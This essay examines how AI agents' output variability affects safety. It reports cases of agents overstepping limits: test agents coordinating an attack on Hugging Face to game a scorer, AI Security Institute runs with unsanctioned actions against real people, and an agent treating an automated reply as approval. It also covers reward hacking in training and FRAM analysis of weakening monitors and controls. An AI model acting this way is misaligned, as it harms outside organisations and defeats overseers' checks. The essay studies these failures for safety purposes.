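The agents also responded to events. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% took part. They divided up the work, and a few agents assigned tasks to the rest. When the list of messages grew too long to use, two agents separately thought of creating a personal mailbox. No one wrote to the first, but the second became popular and other agents copied it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

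One episode looks much like the everyday adjustments that Safety-II describes. A team had agreed that only one agent would update a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate weighed breaking the rule against losing the file and checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case. It announced a countdown so that others could object, then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked the teammate. Elsewhere the same custom was only a formality. An agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did.

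Which agent made which discovery may well have been down to chance. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only one of them had to find a new way to leave messages. But chance doesn't explain why hundreds of others recognised the discovery as useful and built on it.

Both reports have weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the text notes every removal that mattered to the conclusions. The three outside investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the behaviour was. The rough numbers and the order of events are probably more trustworthy than the descriptions of how skilful the behaviour was.

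The failure looks like what Hägele and colleagues call bias, since hundreds of agents kept aiming at the same wrong target for days. This is evidence against the idea that agents on long tasks can only drift. But a single incident can't refute their prediction about what usually happens, and this one seems to fall under the exception they made.

### Purpose and the reading of the situation

The Safety-II argument assumes that workers have a purpose. The agents had one, at least in the sense that they worked steadily towards a result and found ways round whatever blocked them, but it differed from the purpose of the test. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, while the agents were trying to get a passing score. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack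 was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accordingly describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, and fairly cautiously. That is somewhat reassuring about the agent's motive, but an agent can be dangerous without intending harm, like the skipper in Cooper's example, who doesn't want to sink the boat.

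The agents understood much of their situation but were badly wrong about how they would be scored. They noticed when files were missing, when requests were rejected and when other agents made useful discoveries, and many correctly worked out that their task was impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, they knew how to produce the required proof without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to METR, the agents could have passed just by handing in the proof.

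So most of the work on the board, including the attack, went into getting past a check that did not exist. In Ashby's terms, the agents were responding to a disturbance that wasn't there. It was reasonable to believe in the check, since the instructions also told agents that they would fail for using another method, and a human team might have made the same mistake. The agents ran experiments to learn about the scoring, and put their own tasks at risk in some of them, but they apparently never discovered their mistake during the days that METR studied.

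### Learning from one case to the next

Perrier and Bennett are right that a model by itself carries nothing over from one run to another. The agents partly made up for this by writing things down. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left, and the newcomer then directed much of the work. This let the group do things that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have done.

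Notes can't explain everything. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had invented a new kind of board. OpenAI thinks that training had prepared them to do this. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and some began to leave each other messages by unofficial routes during training. When this helped them complete a task, they received a reward, which strengthened the habit.

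Other habits grew in the same way. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how the program behaved. The agent instead found a way to copy the original and earned the reward. In another task, an agent had to give a post a particular time but had no proper way to set it, so it took control of more of the system than it was supposed to. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one training run.

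The research model had therefore learnt across cases, but it had learnt whatever earned a reward. Hospital staff looking back over earlier waves of COVID-19 can ask whether a shortcut that saved time also put patients at risk. A reward for finishing a task depends only on whether the task counted as finished. The evidence here doesn't show agents checking whether their shortcuts create risks.

### Knowing when to stop

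The agents did worst at stopping. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up on any task, and that those with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Many discovered that a task couldn't be done and responded by looking for a way around the test, where a good clerk would have reported the problem. But an agent in an automated test may have had nobody to tell, and Leveson would attribute that to the people who designed the test.

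Only a small minority of the agents stayed out of the attack, and the way it ended doesn't show much restraint either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Agents do seem to respond to clearly stated limits. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This adjustment to the text in front of the model is useful, but the designers had to foresee the limit and write it down. The secretary's phone call was valuable because nobody had done that beforehand.

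Hochstein's doubt about agents' adaptive capacity is therefore too broad. Agents can change how they work when events fall outside the plan, and in July 2026 they did so for days. He wants an on-call engineer to have the judgement to use that ability to serve the system, and to recognise when to leave it alone. People can lack this judgement too. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and a week later the agents' traffic brought the system down.

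## When does random variation help, and when does it harm?

In the dial example, random turns achieved nothing until the regulator could check each one, undo it and try again. Most cases of random variation in AI outputs come down to the same condition. The variation helps if a person or program can select a good output before any output takes effect, and it harms if every output takes effect as it comes. A company that has its refund agent draft ten decisions and keeps one loses only some computing time on the other nine. If the agent carries out all ten, the customer may get several refunds. (The guard who picks a store at random is an exception, because unpredictability protects the goods without anybody selecting anything.)

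### Trying again with a checker

Repeated sampling means running a model several times on the same request and keeping one of the results. Choosing well requires a checker, which is any test, person or program that accepts or rejects an output before it takes effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in software projects with automatic tests for whether a fix works. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt, so a weaker model with many tries and a reliable test could beat a stronger one.

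Extra attempts usually add less than a model's average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), by Srinivasan Iyengar of Microsoft Research India, reports that a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The model falls between agent A, which always solves the same tasks, and agent B, which has the same chance on every task. Extra attempts help only on tasks where an agent behaves like B.

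These figures also count a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the attempts, though someone still has to find it. With thousands of attempts, the small model produced a right answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. For most of the problems, then, the attempts included a right answer that would not be found by choosing the most common one.

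### What a checker lets through

Suppose the refund agent drafts 100 decisions and 20 of them are right. A checker that accepts every right draft and 5% of the wrong ones lets through 20 right drafts and 4 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted drafts are right. If it accepts 25% of the wrong ones, it lets through 20 of each and the share falls to 50%. In general, if $p$ is the agent's success rate, $s$ the share of right outputs that the checker accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

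$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are right} = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts can't raise the share. They only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right output after $N$ attempts is the product of the two:

$$\frac{ps}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right), \qquad q = ps+(1-p)f$$

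where $q$ is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. For the refund agent, this gives the following outcomes per 100 cases:

| Checker | Attempts | Right decision accepted | Wrong decision accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5% of wrong drafts | 1 | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong drafts | 10 | 78 | 16 | 6 |
| Accepts 25% of wrong drafts | 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
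| Accepts 25% of wrong drafts | 10 | about 50 | about 50 | under 1 |

When the checker accepts nothing, the failure is safe because the company can pass the case to a human. Allowing ten attempts turns most of these failures into right decisions, but with the better checker it also raises the number of wrong decisions that take effect from 4 to 16. With that checker, the company gets five right decisions for every wrong one, however many attempts it allows. If one wrong refund costs more than five right ones are worth, the company should not rely on this checker.

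The trade-off gets worse when cases differ in difficulty, because the extra attempts go to the cases that the agent finds hardest. If the agent has no chance of getting a case right, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong drafts will still accept one within ten attempts about 40% of the time, and within 50 attempts about 92% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) therefore distinguishes perfect checkers, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, from imperfect ones, such as a set of software tests or a language model acting as judge. With an imperfect checker, more computing doesn't separate the wrong outputs that pass from the right ones. According to Iyengar, the same research found that the best number of attempts is often small.

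A checker's error rate also depends on what it checks. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming exercises, using the original tests as the checker and a more thorough set to establish which programs really worked. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger model's wrong programs were more nearly right. A company that replaces its model therefore can't assume that $f$ stays the same. The stronger model's accepted programs aren't necessarily worse overall, since it also writes far fewer wrong ones. With hypothetical success rates of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one, the formula implies that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

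Checkers also reject correct outputs. This matters most when there is only one attempt. On a set of software problems, an agent's single attempts succeeded 32.5% of the time, but after a language model filtered them, only 25.1% of the problems ended with an accepted, working fix. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was worth having, because if it rejected a good fix, the agent would probably produce another. A company that cares more about preventing harm than about finishing work may want the strict filter even for one attempt.

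Asking more judges sometimes helps. On difficult science questions, using the majority view of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of right answers by 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 attempts. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because the majority judged many of the wrong answers to be right.

### Voting

A company often has no checker for the work it wants done, or it would not need the model. In majority voting, the outputs serve as a check on one another. The software runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $p$ and three runs are independent, the majority is right with probability

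$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three answers are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Taking the majority of three answers raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but lowers it from 40% to 35%. Voting reinforces the answer the model gives most often, and a model that is right 40% of the time gives the wrong answer more often than the right one.

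When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the mistakes are scattered. A model that gives the correct refund 40% of the time will do well in a large vote if it otherwise gives a different wrong amount on each run, but badly if it gives one particular wrong amount 50% of the time. Random mistakes are therefore easier to deal with than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues distinguish the two as variance and bias.

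Voting doesn't help an agent like A, since all of its votes on a case agree. The votes also have to be independent, but runs of the same model often share mistakes. Finally, the software has to tell when two outputs give the same answer, which is easy with a number or a yes but harder with a letter to a customer.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote can't produce a right answer, the disagreement in it can be useful. If ten runs give ten different refunds, a clerk should look at the case. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. The software samples several answers to a question, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

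$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

In the simplest version, $P(c)$ is the fraction of the answers that fall in group $c$. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a parcel, and the model answers ten times, each time in different words. If six answers give 30 days, two give 14 and two give 60, the semantic entropy is about 1.4 bits. If all ten give 30 days, it is zero. Ordinary entropy, calculated on the wording, would be 3.3 bits in both cases, because every sentence is different. Grouping by meaning removes harmless variation, such as whether Feynman's birthplace is given as "Queens, New York" or "New York City".

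The method relies on random sampling, because a model set to always give its most likely answer would return "14 days" without any sign that other answers were nearly as likely. The method is also an alternative to asking the agent how confident it is. In the Princeton tests, the agent's stated confidence was an unreliable guide to which web research tasks it had failed.

Low semantic entropy is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than high entropy is that it is wrong. A model that learnt last year's returns policy will give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and do not claim that it detects mistakes a model makes consistently. High entropy can also come from an ambiguous request rather than an error. In either case,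 the company needs to collect the samples before it acts on any of them.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built at the technology company Cognizant that uses voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers wanted every move to be correct.

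They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Then it made that move and passed the new position to the next call.

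If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that it is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The researchers measured an error rate of roughly one move in a thousand, which makes the ratio in brackets about 0.001. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand errors in the million-move solution. Each further vote of lead makes an error about a thousand times rarer. A lead of two votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole solution would be right only about a third of the time. A lead of three leaves about one error per billion moves, so the whole solution is almost certain to be right.

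MAKER completed the puzzle with no errors. Most moves needed only the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong far more often. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting depends on runs making different errors, and in an earlier trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two runs of the model had no errors in common.

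Splitting up the work also helped because each MAKER call receives only the current position. A single model writing out the whole solution would have its earlier moves in its context, including the wrong ones, and Sinha and colleagues found that such a history makes further mistakes more likely.

The result shows that unreliable steps can make up a reliable process, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, the current position contains all the information needed to find it, and nothing outside the computer changes during the voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy. A short conventional program solves the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they chose the puzzle to test carrying out instructions over a long period. They regard planning as a separate problem and report only early experiments on it.

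The requirement that $p$ exceed one half is also strict. If the model had favoured a wrong move at just one position, choosing the right one 40% of the time, the wrong move would have had a 77% chance of reaching a three-vote lead first. So a million steps came out right because the model's mistakes were rare and scattered. Random sampling contributed very little to this, since the temperature was zero for the first vote on each move and 0.1 for the others.

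### Whether training narrows the choice

Repeated sampling can't select an answer that the model never produces, and training may reduce the range of answers it does produce. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which samples many answers, checks them, and makes the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts.

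An invented example shows how both can be true. Before training, a model solves each of ten hard problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them every time and the other four never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 60%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the old model would solve nearly all ten, while the new one would still solve only six. Training has made the model less like refund agent B and more like refund agent A.

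Some of the old models' advantage may be an illusion, because a model given enough attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The narrowing may also depend on how developers train. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks. It did better than the original model across many different numbers of attempts and solved some tasks that the original never solved. The gains varied by task, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank. Narrowing therefore seems to be a common but not inevitable effect of this training. Both studies used models much smaller than those that companies now sell.

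Whether a company should mind losing variation depends again on whether it selects among outputs. A company with a good checker loses something when the model stops producing unusual answers. If every output takes effect, the company should prefer the model that solves six problems every time and give the other four to somebody else.

### Actions that take effect at once

Running the refund agent again replaces a wrong draft decision, but if the agent has already paid the wrong customer, a second run may only pay another one. OpenAI reports that in tests in realistic web browsing and office settings, its GPT-6 Astra model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. This is useful progress, but a lower rate helps a particular customer only if the company can stop the remaining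 cases or repair the damage.

Random errors are more likely to cause harm in long tasks, because each step is another chance to make one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them. Checking each step before the next one raises that figure considerably. If the checker accepts every correct step, catches 90% of the wrong ones and makes the agent try those again, then 99.9% of accepted steps are correct, by the formula above. The agent then gets all 100 steps right about 90% of the time. The same checker applied only at the end could reject a bad result, but it could not recall an email the agent sent at step 12.

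A developer may do better to separate an agent's trials from its actions than to make the agent less variable throughout. A coding agent can try five versions of a change in a copy of the program, where failures do no harm, and a reviewer can choose which one to deploy. Separating the two is difficult for many agents because they learn whether a request will work by sending it.

### Rare outputs at scale

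An output that appears once in 10,000 requests will appear about 100 times in a million. A tester who tried 1,000 requests would miss it about nine times out of ten. For a company with millions of customers, a model's rare worst outputs may matter more than its typical ones.

Such a rate may mean that every request carries a one-in-10,000 chance of the bad output, or that one request in 10,000 is of a particular kind that produces it every time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) finds that some researchers study rare failures across different inputs, while others separately study failures that come from random generation. Selection can help only with random failures, because a second attempt at the same request will almost certainly avoid a random failure but will reproduce one that depends on the request.

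An average rate can hide large differences between settings. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found only the four incidents it already knew about, or about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts. All four came from tests by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. The rate within those tests must have been far higher, and in most other work there was no such confusion to cause an incident.

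*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen, using the probability that each request will draw it out. Suppose a model never gives forbidden advice in a test of 1,000 requests. The probability of its doing so may be one in a billion for most requests, but one in 10,000 for the worst few. The method uses these highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. It can therefore warn of failures even when the test produced none. The forecast should be trustworthy only if later users send much the same kinds of request as those in the test.

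A developer may also want examples of a rare failure to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing transcripts that are typical of a model and contain a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample the model until the behaviour turns up, then train a copy of the model on the transcripts that contain it. Because the baseline needs real examples first, it becomes less practical as the behaviour gets rarer.

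### Runs that went out of bounds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered such variation in July 2026. It set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and, to measure the models' full ability, switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Most runs went as intended, but in ten, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

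| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore went out of bounds, but this rate does not measure random variation alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI thinks that hard or impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, although some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

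The instructions also left room for variation. OpenAI notes that they listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

The harm was limited largely by selection before outputs took effect. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project, where changes need a human maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused. The agents' messages to real people went through no such check and arrived as soon as they were sent. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes the margin as narrow in several cases. Its own monitoring came too late to serve as a check, raising the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

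AISI later looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation isolated from live systems, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

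At these rates, repeated sampling is dangerous when the attempts have real effects. Suppose an operator runs an agent ten times on a hard task and keeps the best result. If each run has an independent 6.3% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack across the ten runs is 48%. At 29.2% per run, it is 97%. Discarding the other nine results does not undo what the agent did while producing them. A tester looking for attacks could also miss them, because ten runs of the model with the 6.3% rate would include none slightly more than half the time.

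Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. Such a request lets a person reject an action before it takes effect. In this test, Astra stopped at a suitable point, but no one was there to check the action. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

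AISI's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in a demanding security task without filters. The AISI figures also count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Astra's higher rate may partly come from failing less often once it has started an attack.

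Milder breaches are common. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 12.6% of tests.

It is becoming less safe to assume that agents which go out of bounds will usually fail by chance, as most did in these tests. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes AISI's hardest network test, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error made the test easier by giving both models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, the outcome on this task no longer varied. Such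 a model may still attack something it shouldn't in some runs and not in others, but its operator can't count on the attack failing by chance.

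## What happens when variable outputs feed into other work?

Few companies use an agent's output on its own. A refund agent's decisions go to a payment system, then into the accounts, and perhaps to a manager who reviews a sample. Each step has to handle any variation in those decisions. Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to model how variation spreads through linked activities like these.

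### Activities and their links

Hollnagel's (2018) handbook *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* treats work as a set of functions. A function is an activity that produces a result, such as checking a patient's identity. The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects. The table applies these aspects to the refund agent.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: deciding a refund |
|---|---|---|
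| Input | what starts the function, or what it transforms | the customer's message |
| Output | the result | a decision to pay or refuse |
| Precondition | what must be true before it starts | the customer has logged in |
| Resource | what it needs or uses up while it runs | the order database |
| Control | what guides or regulates it | the refund policy |
| Time | limits on when it happens or how long it takes | an answer is due within a day |

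Two functions are linked when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For example, when a manager revises the refund policy, the output is a new policy that controls every later refund decision. An ordinary flow chart, which records only inputs and outputs, would miss this kind of link.

The handbook tells analysts to focus on variation in a function's output, because variation inside the function affects others only if it reaches the output. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The recipient can use a precise output as it is. An acceptable one needs some adjustment, and an imprecise one needs interpretation or checking, which takes time from other work. If the refund agent writes "refund the customer" without an amount, the clerk who receives it can dampen the variation by looking up the price or amplify it by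 guessing.

### How small variations combine

The normal variation of one person or machine is rarely large enough to cause an accident, according to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a summary on the method's website. But when several functions vary at once, their variations can reinforce one another and produce an effect out of proportion to any one of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

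In the slides *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel (2010) uses the example of an aircraft's jackscrew, a threaded rod that moves the horizontal part of the tail. Mechanics grease the rod and check it for looseness, a sign that the thread has worn. In his diagram, a high workload and the approved maintenance intervals affect both jobs. Longer intervals would therefore mean more wear and fewer chances to find it.

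Hollnagel (2006) derived the idea from stochastic resonance, an effect in physics in which random noise helps a device detect a weak signal. *Stochastic Resonance* (Gammaitoni, Hänggi and colleagues, 1998) lists three ingredients for the effect, which are a threshold, a weak regular signal and a source of noise. Suppose an alarm sounds above a level of 10 and the signal alternates between 2 and 8, so the alarm never sounds. With random noise between −3 and +3 added, it sounds about a sixth of the time when the signal is at 8 and still never when the signal is at 2, so an alarm now shows that the signal is at 8. Too much noise makes the alarm less informative. With noise between −20 and +20, it sounds 45% of the time at 8 and 30% of the time at 2.

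In functional resonance, the ordinary variation of many functions serves as both the signal and the noise. Hollnagel chose the word "functional" because this variation is not random. People behave with some regularity, including when they respond to each other, and in a stable workplace their adjustments come to match over time. An AI model's variation is harder to adjust to where it is random. A clerk can learn that a colleague always rounds refunds up, but can't learn which of tomorrow's refunds a model will get wrong by chance.

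The comparison with physics is limited. According to the handbook, FRAM is mostly qualitative because there is no accepted way to express variability in numbers. An analyst can identify where resonance might occur but can't calculate how likely it is.

The handbook also gives default assumptions about how much each kind of function varies:

| Function carried out by | How often it changes | How large the differences are |
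|---|---|---|
| Technology | rarely | small |
| People | often, sometimes abruptly | large |
| Organisations | slowly | large |

Hollnagel accepts that technology can vary because of wear or poor maintenance, or because nobody fully understands its inner workings, which he thinks is clearly true of software. But an analyst who follows the defaults will treat technology as stable unless there is a reason not to.

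### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM to study loss of control, by which they mean that people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. They analysed a generic AI company constructed from AI developers' public documents. Its staff use an agent to write code for the company's own systems, and its existing safeguards include restricted environments for some agents, automatic monitoring and human review of code.

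| Function | Who carries it out | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | developer | instructions, approvals, a proposed change |
| Generate and execute code | agent | code, an explanation of it, logs |
| Integrate changes | automated tests, an AI reviewer, a human reviewer | code in use |
| Monitor the agent | AI monitors and human analysts | a risk score |
| Provide infrastructure | platform engineers | computing power, network access, logging |
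| Set policies and permissions | safety team, managers, security staff | the agent's standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds |

Analysts examine how the four foreground functions vary and assume that the background functions stay constant during the activity, which here is a single coding task.

Most of the variation comes together at integration, when the reviewer has to combine the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score into one decision to accept or reject. AI companies describe monitoring that happens after the agent has finished, so the score may not arrive in time. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute delay at OpenAI and report that at Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week.

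They could not use FRAM's default for technology because the agent's output ranges from correct code to code with security flaws that look like sensible design choices. They describe this variability as human-like because it is frequent, large and dependent on context. But it occurs at machine speed and scale, without the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people. They suggest extending FRAM to cover functions that are neither human nor ordinary technology.

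The override seems right, but it treats different kinds of variability as one. The listed sources of the agent's variability include random sampling, limited ability, vague instructions and a tendency to be helpful at the expense of caution, but only the sampling is random. A FRAM model can record that the agent's output was imprecise, but not whether it would be imprecise again on the next run. The remark about awareness is also too broad, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed events closely.

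### Four ways that safeguards can weaken

Carlucci and colleagues looked for resonance by asking what would happen if several functions were simultaneously at the merely acceptable end of their normal range. They found four patterns.

Controls can drift in the same direction. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the number of changes to review grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but staff make them all under the same pressures, such as productivity and too many false alarms. The analysis treats policy-setting as a foreground function here because it varies over months. Using another method, Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks describe controls but not who keeps the policies behind them up to date, which would make such drift easier to overlook.

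Suppose 1% of the agent's changes contain a security flaw. If the number of changes rises from 1,000 to 3,000 a month, the number of flawed changes rises from 10 to 30.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes per month | 10 | 30 |
| Share the developer misses | 50% | 60% |
| Share the tests miss | 40% | 50% |
| Share the reviewer misses | 30% | 45% |
| Share the monitor misses | 50% | 65% |
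| Flaws per month that nobody catches | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The number of undetected flaws has risen almost ninefold, even though the agent is no more error-prone than before and no safeguard misses more than one and a half times the share of flaws it originally missed.

A model upgrade can suddenly produce a similar gap, because the new model behaves differently while the alert thresholds and the reviewers' habits still suit the old one. Iyengar's comparison of programming tests gives this worry some support, since the same tests passed a far larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's.

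The agent's own work can also become the standard by which people judge it. The agent reads the company's code before each task, then adds more code, tests and documentation, which it will read before the next one. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias may gradually enter the tests meant to reveal it.

The last pattern concerns the explanation that the agent sends with its code. A reviewer who reads it first tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Their claim is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

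None of these patterns depends on random variation. An agent that always gave the same output for the same input could still have a consistent bias or write a persuasive explanation, and its controls could still drift.

### A chain in which nothing fails

An invented case shows the effect of a persuasive explanation. A developer at the refund company asks the agent to make the refund page faster. Like most requests, this one is brief, and it doesn't mention security. The agent finds that the page confirms the customer's identity twice, removes the second check and explains that it duplicated the first. This is a reasonable reading of the code, but a former employee had added the second check to stop intruders who had taken over a customer's account.

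The developer sees that the page is faster, skims the explanation and submits the change. The automated tests pass because none covers a stolen account. An AI reviewer agrees that the two checks look the same. The human reviewer reads the explanation, confirms that the code matches it and approves. Half an hour later, the monitor gives the session a moderately high risk score, but the change is already in use.

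In FRAM's terms, the request and the explanation were acceptable rather than precise, and the score was late. On most days, the same habits let the company make sound changes quickly. Making just one output more precise could have damped the variation, for example by adding to the request that all identity checks must stay.

Hollnagel calls the results of resonance emergent and "non-causal", which seems an overstatement. An investigator could trace this case from cause to effect at every link. FRAM helps by drawing attention to ordinary steps that someone looking for a failure would overlook.

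### What this analysis cannot establish

FRAM is meant to model work as done, which analysts learn about by observing and interviewing people. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work as imagined. Their patterns are hypotheses about what might happen in an AI company, and they say they have not confirmed any of them. To confirm them, a company would need records over time, such as the number and age of its permission exceptions, the number of changes per reviewer, and the delay between an alert and a response.

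The analysis also involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers used a language model to help find links and suggest patterns, and other analysts might have produced a different model of the problem. They dropped two early candidates, including one in which the agent leaked data through side effects, which was unrealistic given the company's existing safeguards. They don't rank the four patterns by likelihood or severity because the public record contains too little data.

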